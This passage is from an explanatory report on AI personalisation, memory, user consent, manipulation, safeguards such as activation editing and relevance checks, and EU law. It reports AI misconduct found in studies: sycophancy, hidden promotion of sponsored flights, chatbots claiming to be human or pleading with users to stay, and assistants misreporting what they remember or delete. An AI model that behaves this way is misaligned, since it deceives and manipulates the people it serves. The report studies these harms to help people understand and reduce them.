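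Later studies with real people support parts of this account. Cheng and colleagues' participants preferred the chatbot that agreed with them, so people do reward at least one kind of bad advice with their approval. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a model on 56,283 real conversations to predict which replies would change people's minds, then used it to choose among at least 12 possible replies at each step. This made two open models 2.3 points more persuasive and slightly less accurate. But they selected replies for opinion change rather than approval, and giving the selecting model personal data added less than a point. Neither study shows that a commercial assistant has learned to single out susceptible users.

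The evidence for a substantial effect is therefore strongest for sycophancy. The largest test was of tailored arguments, and it found a gain of less than half a point, while studies have so far found targeting of vulnerable users only in simulations. Several studies show that memory can make models agree with users more, and randomised experiments show that agreement changes how people judge their own behaviour. However, no study described here has given people an assistant that remembers them and measured whether its extra agreement changes what they decide. *Tailored to you* came closest, since its participants talked to a chatbot with memory about their relationships, but it did not measure how often the chatbot took their side.

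## Have users consented to being profiled and influenced?

Consent to personalisation can mean agreeing to at least four things: a service collecting information, inferring traits from it, adapting its answers, and influencing decisions. Someone who turns on an assistant's memory to avoid repeating themselves has not clearly agreed to have it take their side more often.

When Maria typed that mathematics stressed her, she knew the company would collect that sentence. She may not have expected the assistant to infer from her grammar that she needed simpler advice. She would probably welcome adaptations such as short modules that fit around her night shifts. But even if she agreed to all this, she would not have agreed to let the assistant influence her by mentioning her exam panic as she hesitates over a payment. A privacy policy and a memory switch mainly cover collection and adaptation,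 so she learns much less from them about inference and influence.

### What makes consent valid?

In medical ethics, patients give valid consent if they are capable of deciding, know and understand the relevant facts, and choose without undue pressure. They must also give permission, and they can withdraw it. A signature on a form the patient did not understand does not meet this standard, and neither would a click on "I agree" below a privacy policy the user has not read.

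The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, sets similar conditions for consent. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. People must give it through a clear action, so silence and pre-ticked boxes don't count. Withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. Consent is less likely to count as freely given if a company refuses to serve people who withhold data the service doesn't need.

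A company does not always need consent to process ordinary personal data. It may do so because a contract with the user requires it, or because it has a legitimate interest that the user's interests do not outweigh. A chatbot company might therefore be allowed to remember, without asking first, that someone likes short answers. That user would not have consented in the ethical sense, even though the company had obeyed the law.

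The rules are stricter for special category data, which includes health, ethnicity, religion, politics and sexual orientation. A company may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies, and legitimate interest is not one of them. For a general chatbot, the most relevant exception is explicit consent, meaning an express statement of agreement. A user who types "I have asthma" has not given explicit consent for the company to keep that information.

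Inferred attributes can fall under the same rule. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of someone's partner can amount to processing sensitive data, because the name may reveal sexual orientation. If an assistant infers a user's religion from their recipes and stores it without their knowledge, the user can hardly have given explicit consent.

The EU is revising the GDPR, but the reform had not changed these conditions by early December 2026. The European Commission proposed the changes in November 2025 as part of a package to cut companies' compliance costs (Rijo, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, 2026). The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They want to keep the existing definition of personal data and make it easier to train AI, but they still have to negotiate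 a final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *AI*, by the privacy group noyb, argues that the member states' version would create "massive loopholes for AI".

### Who decides what ChatGPT remembers?

*The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied the ChatGPT histories of 80 people, mostly in Europe and the United States, who had used their right under the GDPR to get a copy of their data. The histories of 65 participants contained a total of 2,050 memory entries. For each entry, the researchers searched the user's preceding message for commands such as "remember", "store" or "note that". They found one for only 84 entries (4%), and concluded that ChatGPT had created the other 96% without being asked. Their search would have missed requests worded differently, such as "From now on, call me Sam", so the true share may be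 slightly lower than 96%.

Zaman and Hoque (2026) found much the same in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, a larger study of the histories of 1,057 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. They classified more than 95% of memory entries as automatic, even after searching for commands in several languages and allowing for spelling mistakes.

OpenAI says that ChatGPT may save useful details without being asked, so these figures do not show that it broke a promise. The sensitive entries are harder to defend, because OpenAI also says it trains ChatGPT not to remember sensitive information unless the user asks. Dash and colleagues found special category data in only 7% of entries, or roughly 140, but these were spread across many people. They found at least one such entry for 54% of participants, and health information for 35%. The Columbia Journalism Review article *Your Chatbot's Memory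 of You Can Shape the Information You See* (2026) says that 28% of the entries contained sensitive data, but in the paper that is the share with any personal data, including names.

GPT-4o classified the entries and agreed with human annotators only 74% of the time in a sample of 100, so all these percentages are approximate. The 28% also seems too low as a legal estimate, because the GDPR counts any information relating to an identifiable person as personal data, which would cover most of what an assistant stores about a named user.

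Legal categories also miss some of the information most useful to a manipulator. Dash and colleagues found that 52% of entries described something psychological, such as a wish, a belief or an emotion. One such entry records that a user is afraid of failure, especially in big career decisions. This need not count as special category data, but anyone who wanted to frighten that user into buying a training course would find it more useful than knowing their religion.

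Most memory entries (84%) were directly grounded in what users had written, but memory can still change the meaning of a remark by making it permanent. Zaman and Hoque found personal health data in 21% of conversations, and report that ChatGPT sometimes turned a temporary symptom into a lasting diagnosis. A user who mentions sleeping badly this week might, for example, be recorded as having insomnia. That user agreed to discuss a bad week, but may not have expected the assistant to use that remark a year later.

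### Can users see and control what a service knows?

The companies reply that users can control this. CJR counted the phrase "You're in control" five times in OpenAI's documentation on memory. ChatGPT users can read their saved memories, delete them or switch the feature off. Many people also want personalisation. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, more than half of respondents in every demographic group said they would turn on each of four kinds of personalisation, including one that uses any data the company has about them. Requests for permission before saving each new memory would soon annoy people, who would learn to click them away.

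This defence of automatic memory is reasonable for people who know about it, but 68% of the ChatGPT users in the field study by Wang and colleagues did not know that ChatGPT had a list of saved memories. Among users whose list contained something, 55% did not know. People cannot use a control they don't know about, so their failure to delete anything is little evidence that they agree.

After reading their lists, 42% of participants did not want to change anything, 23% wanted to edit the list for privacy reasons, and the rest were unsure. When asked, 91% said they would go on using memory. That acceptance seems to support the companies, but only 26% still wanted to keep the feature on at the end of the study, after they had put 13 questions to their personalised chatbots. Wang and colleagues conclude that people learn much more from experiencing personalisation than from being informed about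 it.

The drop could have other explanations. The researchers had told everyone to switch personalisation on, so some participants may just have wanted their old settings back. The chatbots also gave fairly generic answers, so people may have found personalisation useless rather than intrusive. The drop is therefore weak evidence that people objected to profiling. It does suggest that the 91% had not formed a settled view. A company that asks new users for permission only once, before they have seen the feature work, would be relying on similarly unsettled views.

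Users could also try asking the assistant what it knows. Wang and colleagues tested this with the simplest fact available, the user's name.

| Chatbot and situation | Said it knew the name | Gave a wrong name | Said it did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, name in custom instructions | 154 | 9 of the 154 | 97 |
| ChatGPT, no name in custom instructions | 36 | 15 of the 36 | 113 |
| Gemini, name probably available | 67 | 19 of the 67 | 333 |

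ChatGPT told 39% of users who had given it a name that it didn't know their name. Some of the correct names in the second row may have come from the user's account, which would be harmless. But a user who is told "I don't know your name" cannot conclude that the assistant doesn't have it, and there is little reason to expect better answers to harder questions, such as whether it has inferred their income.

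Deleting information does not always work. CJR reports that in a test by Bogen in July 2025, systems sometimes deleted memories on request but at other times could bring deleted ones back. This may happen because a detail survives in the original conversation, which ChatGPT can search even after the user deletes the saved entry. If so, a single remark can create a memory, but removing it means finding and deleting the entry and every chat that mentions it. That is hard to reconcile with the rule that withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

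### Pupils and other children

A pupil whose school uses an AI tutor usually cannot refuse it without missing the lesson, so even an enthusiastic "yes" is not freely given. Often nobody asks the pupil. When a teacher types "learning disability" into a feedback tool, the child may not know about the label or that it changes the comments on their essay. Schools in the EU can often rely on their public duty to teach rather than on consent. This is sensible, because lessons could hardly continue if every pupil could veto every tool, but it means the school has to judge whether the tailoring is good for the child.

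Outside school, the GDPR lets children consent to online services for themselves from the age of 16, and countries may lower this to 13. Below that age a parent must agree. Texas bars digital services from sharing or selling a minor's identifying information without a parent's permission, according to the state Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Launches Investigations*.

These rules only work if the service knows who is a child. Kentucky's Attorney General has sued Character Technologies, which makes the companion app Character.AI, alleging that the app lacked effective age checks and parental controls, so children discussed subjects such as self-harm without their parents' knowledge. The state also accuses the company of later reusing people's data to train its model, according to law firm FKKS's summary, *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*. If that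 is true, even a parent who had agreed to the chats would not have agreed to the training.

Requiring parental consent also has drawbacks. A teenager who asks a chatbot about being gay, or about violence at home, may have good reasons to keep the question from a parent. A parent can also agree to a child's use of an app without understanding how it responds when the child tries to leave. Parental consent is therefore a poor substitute for rules about what a company may do to any child, regardless of who has consented.

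### People in someone else's chats

If Maria asks her assistant how to support a sister who has had a miscarriage, the assistant receives health data about the sister, who may never have used the assistant herself. Some of the saved memories that participants showed Wang and colleagues included details about friends and children. Linked email accounts also contain other people's information, because other people wrote many of the messages in an inbox.

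The GDPR exempts Maria because it does not apply to purely personal activities, but it still applies to the company that stores what she types. Maria's sister could in principle ask the company what it holds about her. But she would have to know that the conversation took place, and the company might be unable to find her under "my sister", so in practice she cannot refuse, correct or withdraw anything.

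If Maria mentions her sister's miscarriage when asking an AI service for advice, Maria's consent alone cannot settle how the service may use that information, because it is also about her sister. It would be absurd to require the sister's consent before Maria could ask, since people have always discussed their families with friends and doctors. But the service could answer Maria without saving anything about her sister, and could refuse to use such details for advertising.

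### When a company sells its chats

Character Technologies filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and put its assets up for sale. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) states that these assets included the private conversations of more than 21 million American accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The first bidder for the platform was Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a company founded one day before Character.AI selected it. Hong's *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (2026) reports that Character.AI asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret.

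Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*, read the contract that Character.AI and the buyer signed in November. The contract required a court order letting the chats move "without requiring any further consent of any third parties". Character.AI's privacy promises would expire when the sale closed, and the buyer made none for afterwards.

Forty-two attorneys general objected to the plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. The Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users' Private Chats* (2026) says that the buyer would not have to honour requests to delete data and could resell the chats, although Character.AI had told users it would not sell their personal information. The chatbots had given some users even stronger assurances. Jones (2026) recounts in *Character.AI's December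 Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* that when consumer groups tested a character posing as a therapist, it promised that "Anything you share here stays just between you and me".

The company argues that its privacy policy already permits the transfer, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). It also said in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that without a suitable offer it would have to wind the platform down, and that many users would be upset to lose their characters and old conversations. On 2 December, the company announced in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026) that Smirks and Pangs had won with a bid of more than $32 million. It said that the buyer would keep the service running, that the sale was not to a data buyer, and that no under-18 accounts would transfer.

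Excluding those accounts only partly answers one of the strongest objections, because some children will have registered as adults, and an account that now belongs to a 19-year-old may contain chats from when they were 16. The court still had to approve the sale, with a hearing due on 7 and 8 December. It had also ordered an independent privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data, according to North Carolina's attorney general, whom Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) quotes.

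Even if the privacy policy makes it lawful to transfer users' chats to the company's buyer, accepting the policy is weak evidence of consent, because users did not know who would buy the company or what the buyer would do. The most direct solution would be to ask each user whether to transfer their chats or delete them. Users who love the app could keep it, and the buyer would lose only the conversations that people did not want it to have. This could lower the sale price, which matters to the company's creditors, but they have a weak claim to money raised by selling other people's therapy sessions.

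### Could consent make manipulation acceptable?

People sometimes want others to bypass their reasoning. They pay hypnotists to help them stop smoking and trainers to shout at them. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens. By this reasoning, a runner who asks an assistant to shame them out of bed is using it to carry out their own decision. Forbidding this to protect the runner's autonomy would overrule a choice they made rationally.

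The three accounts of manipulation treat this case differently. If manipulation is hidden influence, full disclosure ends it. On Noggle's account, an assistant that makes the runner feel more shame than a late start deserves is still manipulating them, but consent can make the manipulation permissible, much as it permits a punch in a boxing match. Klenk's account is the hardest to satisfy, because a company could have the user's permission and still not care whether its methods show them any reasons.

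Critics can answer that informed consent to manipulation is nearly impossible to get. Many tactics work best when people do not notice them, so explaining them in advance would weaken them, and general permission to "persuade" would be too vague to count as informed. Disclosure does not reliably protect people either. In the e-book experiments, most readers still chose sponsored books despite the warning and "Sponsored" labels. Some users of companion apps may not know what is influencing them. In *The Ticker Tape*, Phillips asked several companion chatbots whether they were human, and some said they were. The characters may only have been staying in role, but a user who believes them cannot give informed consent to influence by a machine.

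Phillips goes further and argues that companion AI amounts to experimenting on people without their consent. The comparison fits companies that test different messages to see which keeps people talking. A university running the same test would normally have to tell participants about the study and let them leave. But shops and newspapers have long tested prices and headlines without asking, and few people think this wrongs their customers. The comparison is more convincing when the test uses someone's loneliness or fear than when it changes the colour of a button.

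Withdrawing consent can also be difficult, because manipulation can damage the judgement a person needs to change their mind. The runner can stop the insults after breakfast, but someone who asked a companion to be clingy may find months later that they stay because it pleads with them. Most of the people who kept writing to the companion built by De Freitas and colleagues repeated that they wanted to leave, so they had clearly withdrawn any agreement to the conversation.

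I think consent can justify a particular tactic if it serves a goal the user has chosen, and the user knows roughly how it works and can end it by plainly saying "stop" once. Reminders about his grandchildren could meet these conditions for the retired postal worker who wants them. Most commercial steering does not, because the shopper has not chosen the sponsor's goal. Someone might knowingly accept a persuasive shopping assistant in return for a free service, as people accept adverts on television. That bargain would be easier to defend if the person could also get an affordable version without the persuasion.

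### Contextual integrity as an alternative

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the hidden-influence account of manipulation, has proposed a different way to judge uses of information, which she calls contextual integrity. On this view, privacy means the appropriate flow of information, rather than secrecy or personal control. A flow is appropriate if it respects the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Judging a flow involves asking whom the information is about, who sends and receives it, what kind of information it is and on what terms it is passed on. For example, a doctor who learns of a patient's drinking problem from the patient may tell a specialist who treats the same patient, but giving the same information to the patient's employer would violate the norms of medicine.

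This theory explains some reactions that consent explains poorly. Maria linked her health records to her assistant for medical reasons, so using them to recommend a course would be inappropriate even though she connected them herself. She may tell the assistant about her sister's miscarriage to get advice, but the assistant may not pass this on to an advertiser, and nobody needs to trace the sister to reach that conclusion. Someone who confided in a "therapist" character would expect something like a therapist's discretion, and a sale to an unknown buyer would violate that expectation. The theory also helps with ordinary personalisation. Wang and colleagues point out that using race may be welcome in book recommendations but objectionable in a loan decision.

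The theory is harder to apply to an all-purpose assistant, which can act as a tutor, a doctor and a shop. Such assistants are too new to have settled norms, and users disagree about where the boundaries should be. In the instructions that people wrote for Wang and colleagues, 22% did not want personalisation for work or professional topics, while 9% wanted it only for work. Existing norms can also be bad. If everyone came to expect chatbot companies to sell what users tell them, that would not make the practice any better, so Nissenbaum also asks whether a norm serves people's interests and the purposes of the setting.

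Consent still has a role, because in many settings permission is one of the conditions for sharing information. A patient can allow a doctor to speak to an employer, and Maria could allow her assistant to consider her health when it suggests courses. But contextual integrity concerns where information goes more than how the recipient uses it. A health assistant that uses a patient's symptoms to frighten them into unnecessary treatment has manipulated them, even though the information stayed in the right setting.

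## Which design safeguards reduce the harm?

A developer could have intervened at several points to stop Maria's assistant from sending her back to algebra. The assistant could have saved nothing about her bad evening, or kept her remark about it out of an answer about courses. The developer could also have weakened the model's internal guess based on her name, or shown Maria the guess so that she could correct it. Researchers have tried versions of all these safeguards, mostly in small experiments.

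### Storing less

The simplest rule is opt-in memory, under which an assistant saves only what users ask it to save. With this rule, ChatGPT would have kept only about 4% of the memory entries that Dash and colleagues studied. But users would have to repeat themselves, and people who had never heard of the feature would not benefit from it.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *"Personality vs. Personalization" in AI Systems* suggests a middle course, in which the default depends on the subject. A service might keep a conversation about restaurants but not one about the user's mental health, and delete what it keeps after a fixed period. It could also process intimate details on the user's device, although this may not work for tasks that need a lot of text or many steps of reasoning. The Forum also wants companies to test whether deletion removes information or only suppresses it temporarily,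 because a chatbot may wrongly tell a user that it has carried out a request.

A service can also store what people have said in conversations instead of demographic labels. This seemed a poor trade-off for GPT-5.1 in tests by Zhong and colleagues, because conversations made its predictions less stereotyped but also less accurate. QwQ-32B, a Chinese reasoning model, did better. Its predictions had an average correlation with people's real answers of 0.40 when it had no information, 0.61 with a demographic profile and about 0.58 with conversations. With the profile, it placed 67% of people closer to their group's typical answers than they really were. With conversations, the figure was 52%, about what chance would produce. But for Qwen2.5-72B the figure stayed at 72% with conversations, so developers have to check whether this safeguard works for their model.

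### Changing the model's internal picture of the user

An assistant with an empty memory can still infer a user's traits from the current conversation. In *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wu and Le (2026) looked inside five fairly small models for the effect of demographic cues, such as cultural references, foods or hobbies. They had GPT-4o write pairs of conversations on the same topics, one containing these cues and the other containing neutral details. Both conversations ended with a request for five films.

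At each of its layers, a model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Yan and colleagues recorded the activation at the end of each conversation and subtracted the neutral one from the one with cues. They did this at the layers that carried the cue's effect, which they found by activation patching. This means copying activations from one conversation into another to see which ones change the output. They then measured the size of the difference:

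signal = ‖activation with cues − neutral activation‖ ÷ ‖activation for the film request alone‖

The bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, treated as an arrow in space. The correlation between the size of the signal and the change in the recommended films reached 0.87. Cues suggesting a Black user or a child changed the recommended films in all five models, while cues suggesting a White user changed them in none.

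To suppress a cue, the researchers averaged these differences over many conversations, which gave them a direction, v, with a length of one. While the model wrote its answer, they changed its activation, h, like this:

new h = h − α × (v · h) × v

Here v · h measures how far the activation points along the cue's direction, and α is the strength of the edit. Suppose an activation had only two numbers, 3 and 4, and v pointed along the first. Setting α to 1 would give 0 and 4, which removes the cue's component exactly. Setting α to 5 would give −12 and 4, which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction.

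At strength 5, this edit lowered the share of race-associated films in Qwen3-8B's lists by 12.8 percentage points, or about 0.6 of a film in a list of five, in conversations that also contained age cues. Editing a random direction instead changed almost nothing. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by at most 2.8 points.

Telling the model to ignore demographics would be easier, but this sometimes made Mistral's stereotyping worse. Yan and colleagues report that their edit was up to 9.2 times as effective as the instruction on Qwen3-8B. That figure is based on differences in meaning between film descriptions, which can also grow when an edit just disturbs the answer. Their counts of stereotyped films are more informative. The edit made the targeted kind of film significantly rarer in seven of 18 combinations of model and cues, but only three of those seven showed no effect on films linked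 to the user's other trait. With Mistral, for example, gender-associated films fell by 16.9 points while race-associated ones hardly changed, but with Qwen3-8B, race- and age-associated films fell together.

The edit can also remove adaptation that people want. A model that no longer reacts to signs that a user is a child may stop choosing suitable films for children. Someone could add the direction instead of subtracting it, which would strengthen the stereotype. Yan and colleagues therefore present the method as a diagnostic tool, not a finished safeguard. They tested the edit on only three models, with artificial conversations and film requests. A cue such as a Kwanzaa celebration is also a topic, so part of what they removed may have been the topic rather than the model's guess about the user's race.

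### Asking whether personal information is relevant

A service could instead keep personal information and use it only where it helps. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, measured how well 13 models do this. (A different team ran the field study of 800 chatbot users.) Their benchmark, PRISK, contains 3,000 test cases. Each simulated user had a profile of ten attributes, including age, job, health and preferences, and a set of artificial past conversations. The models answered with access to the profile, the conversations, both or neither.

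A second model scored whether each answer included needless personal details and whether it drifted towards the user's opinions. For advice questions, the researchers also calculated useful-item recall, which is the share of options useful to that user that appeared in the answer. An answer that gives four of ten useful options has a recall of 40%. The table averages the results over all 13 models, and higher is better.

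| Measure | No personal information | Past conversations | Profile | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids irrelevant personal details | 100% | 95% | 51% | 54% |
| Mentions useful options | 81% | 55% | 43% | 40% |
| Resists sycophancy | 87% | 67% | 31% | 25% |

Giving models both kinds of information lowered the three scores by 45.9, 41.7 and 61.7 percentage points. The first drop looks worse than it is, because a model with no personal information has nothing irrelevant to mention. Accuracy on maths, common-sense and general knowledge questions fell by at most 4.3%, so the irrelevant details were probably more often annoying than misleading. The drop in sycophancy scores is more serious, because 94.8% of the answers switched sides when the researchers reversed a preference in the profile.

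Past conversations did less damage than profiles, which supports storing history instead of labels. But the comparison was not quite even, because software first ran a relevance check to decide whether a question needed any past conversations.

As a more explicit check, Wang, Wu and colleagues had five of the models reason about whether the profile and conversations were necessary before answering. The average score for avoiding irrelevant details rose from 53% to 91%, but recall of useful items rose only from 35% to 43%, and resistance to sycophancy only from 12% to 40%. Without personal information, the same models had averaged 81% on both measures.

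This pattern makes sense because a model can easily cut a pointless mention of someone's divorce but is less likely to identify an option it did not generate. A factual floor, like the one in the smoking audit, deals with omissions more directly, but someone has to write it for each subject. The relevance check needs some extra computing but works on any question.

### Showing users the model's guesses

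Users can often spot a wrong guess about themselves more easily than the developer can. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built TalkTuner, a chatbot with a panel beside the conversation. The panel shows the model's current guesses about the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status, and its confidence in each as a percentage.

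The percentages come from probes, which multiply each of 5,120 internal numbers by a learned weight, add the results and convert the total into a probability. Users can overrule a guess, for instance by setting "male" to 100%. The system then adds a matching direction to the model's activations, much as Yan and colleagues subtract one. In tests with 30 questions per trait, a second model used the answers to identify the researchers' chosen value with at least 93% accuracy. In one alarming case, the chatbot had suggested direct flights to Hawaii, but said none were available once the researchers set the user's status to low.

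Nineteen people, most of them students or researchers, tried the panel. After six exchanges, its guesses about age, gender and education were right 78% of the time. Over whole conversations, they were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%). Nearly half the participants noticed biased answers while using the controls, and one woman got better answers by telling the model that she was a man. Participants strongly wanted to see the guesses, but five found them uncomfortable and seven worried about privacy.

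One man kept getting suggestions for dresses because the model took him for a woman, and he would have been happy with stereotypical suggestions for men. Chen and colleagues conclude that control may serve some users better than automatically removing every bias. But this leaves correction to the people the model misjudges, and someone with little money may not enjoy having to click "low". The panel also covers only traits for which someone has built a probe.

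In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had a language model draw conclusions from the ChatGPT histories of 18 people and link each conclusion to the messages behind it. These conclusions show what a company could infer, not what ChatGPT had inferred. Participants rated 215 conclusions. They thought 77% were accurate, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one.

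The discomfort had two main causes, and each needs a different control. Some conclusions were wrong, and people wanted to correct them. For example, someone pasted in a job advert and the system mistook its details for facts about that person. Other conclusions were accurate but private, and people wanted to restrict who could use them, which a single delete button does not let them do. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using the conclusions to improve conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with use by advertisers (2.58) or by outside services that act on a user's behalf (2.34).

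*Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) proposes a tool called Latent Mirror that would combine the two approaches. For example, it might show a user that the model had inferred a chronic illness, quote the one passing remark that led to the inference, and let the user remove the inference from the model's computations. Latent Mirror is only a proposal so far, but companies may have a commercial reason to build something like it. *What should AI forget?* (2026) cites a study in which people rated a chatbot with memory higher when they could see the memory and lower when they could not.

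### What users can do themselves

Users can try to protect themselves before companies add controls. When Maier and colleagues repeated the flight-booking test, they also tried four short requests that the customer could add. The table gives the share of trials in which the assistant recommended the expensive, sponsored flight.

| Request added by the customer | Ten open models | Two OpenAI models |
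|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The customer's request for a table worked best, and the result barely depended on which model graded the replies. A company-side system prompt telling GPT-4o to serve only the customer reduced sponsored recommendations from 45% to 26%, while the table request reduced them to zero.

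It is less clear that the table itself was responsible for the improvement, because the model was also told to choose the cheapest acceptable flight, and that rule worked almost as well without a table. Someone choosing a novel or a mattress has no such simple rule, and a sponsor's assistant could fill the table with flattering descriptions. The model was also given the flights to compare. An assistant that searches for flights itself could leave out the cheap one, and then the table would not help.

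Maier and colleagues recommend teaching the trick in schools. This would cost little, and it gives people something to do, unlike the "Sponsored" labels that made little difference in the e-book experiments. But they do not expect it to help someone desperate for money whose assistant suggests a payday loan. The ten open models promoted payday lenders in 958 of 1,000 trials. Maier and colleagues think only safety training can prevent this.

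### Testing before and after release

Developers need to know whether any of these measures work in their own products. The three main ways of testing personalised systems have different strengths.

| Method | What it does well | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Changes one trait at a time, cheaply and before release | Artificial cues can exaggerate, hide or reverse a bias |
| Experiments with people | Measure what people choose or believe afterwards | Slow and expensive, and usually too short to detect gradual effects |
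| Data donated by real users | Reveals what a service has stored and how it treats people it knows | Available only after release, from volunteers who may be unusual, and very private |

The field study of ChatGPT and Gemini users is the strongest reason not to rely on simulations alone, because the film stereotypes that appeared with nearly every simulated user largely vanished with real ones. PRISK's results may be similarly exaggerated, since its profiles list all ten attributes, while a real service has a lot of information about some users and very little about others. Only experiments with people can show whether an answer changes a decision, since counting manipulative cues does not measure this.

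The methods work better together. A company could replay donated histories to each updated model, as Jain and colleagues did with students' conversations, before releasing it. The company would have to protect those histories carefully and ask the donors again before using them for anything else.

Small technical errors can also ruin an audit. When Maier and colleagues first tried to repeat the flight experiment, they limited the grading model to 64 tokens (short pieces of text). It used them all on hidden reasoning and gave no verdict, so the measured rate of sponsored recommendations was 4.7% instead of roughly 65%. In another version, the grader could read the assistant's private reasoning and counted the word "sponsoring" there as disclosure to the customer, so the measured rate of concealment was 3% instead of about 96%. A company could pass its own audit because of such a mistake, which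 is a good reason to publish the code and raw answers with the result.

### What the companies promise

OpenAI has made the most specific promises about advertising, above all that adverts do not influence ChatGPT's answers. MediaPost's *Ads Are Coming To, Well, Me With Strict Guardrails, Search-Like Format* reports that the company has also promised not to optimise for the time people spend in ChatGPT. A company that wanted to prolong conversations would have a reason to use the companion apps' tactics.

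OpenAI also publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. According to Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update*, the February 2025 version barred developers from presenting a model as neutral while secretly pushing an agenda. It also barred the model from steering users by emphasising some viewpoints and leaving out others. The models have not always behaved this way. In tests by Maier and colleagues, GPT-4o failed to disclose the sponsorship 71% of the time when it mentioned a sponsored flight. One difficulty is that the models are also supposed to obey the businesses that build on them. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a chain of command covering instructions from OpenAI, developers and users.

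The advertising has grown quickly. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the total at 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers in October 2026. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* announced a test of Sponsored Agents, which let people who click on an advert chat with an agent sponsored by the business. The promise of independent answers applies to ChatGPT's own answers. A sponsor's agent is closer to the persuading chatbot in the e-book experiments, although people who click on an advert know they are talking to a seller.

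Anthropic has ruled out advertising in its assistant, Claude. Its *Claude is a space to think* argues that Claude's only incentive should be to give a helpful answer. Slashdot's *Anthropic Pledges To Keep Claude Ad-free* reports that the pledge covers sponsored links, advertisers' influence on answers and unrequested product placements. The ban removes one motive for steering users, but a company funded by subscriptions still gains when people feel they cannot do without its product.

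Meta's promise to keep conversations away from its advertising systems covers Muse but not Meta AI. Google's researchers have published a method for measuring manipulation, which outsiders could apply to Google's assistants. For memory, OpenAI and Meta mainly offer controls that users have to set themselves.

Outsiders could check some of these promises. ChatGPT's Plus plan carries no adverts, so an auditor could use free and Plus accounts to ask for product recommendations, then compare how often current advertisers appear in the answers. A difference would not prove that advertisers had influenced the answers, because the plans may use different models, but OpenAI would have to explain it.

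### Why switching personalisation off is not neutral

A company that stops personalising to avoid these problems still makes assumptions about its users, because every answer assumes something about the reader, such as how much English they understand or how much money they have. Without information about the user, these assumptions come from the model's defaults, which Zhong and colleagues call its "default culture". When models predicted people's values without knowing anything about them, the average correlation with real answers ranged from 0.34 for Llama 3.1 70B to 0.60 for Qwen2.5-7B. Each model predicted essentially the same answers for everyone, so its predictions fit only people whose values happened to match them. Generic answers can therefore cause problems too, which is one side of the personalisation double bind.

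Some adaptation also protects people, such as plainer English for a pupil who is still learning it, or advice that suits a child's age.

Switching personalisation off also leaves much of the harm in place. In the PRISK tests, when people were clearly in the wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash sided with them 67.5% of the time even without a profile of them. A profile made this worse, but most of the sycophancy was already there. A travel assistant can also push a sponsored flight on a user it knows nothing about.

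For many questions, a service can ask the user instead of guessing or giving a generic answer. Before recommending a course, Maria's assistant could have asked whether she felt comfortable with algebra. Answering would have taken her a few seconds, and the assistant would not have needed to guess from her name, her grammar or her remark from before the exam.

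## What does the law forbid, and what would new proposals add?

Maria's assistant had no legal duty to ask her about algebra before recommending a course. Neither the EU nor the United States has a general ban on manipulation or stereotyping by AI systems. The existing rules depend on a service's purpose, what it sells and how seriously it harms someone. Many are recent, so courts have had little time to interpret them.

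The EU's AI Act comes closest to banning manipulation. Since February 2025, two paragraphs of its Article 5 have prohibited certain kinds of harmful influence. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### Technique, distortion and significant harm

Article 5(1)(a) applies only if a regulator can establish three things. First, the system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. Second, the technique aims to materially distort someone's behaviour, or does so, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision and so leading them to a decision they would not otherwise have made. Third, that decision causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

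Article 5(1)(b) prohibits systems that exploit a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The rule still requires distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but it does not require any particular technique, so a system can break it openly.

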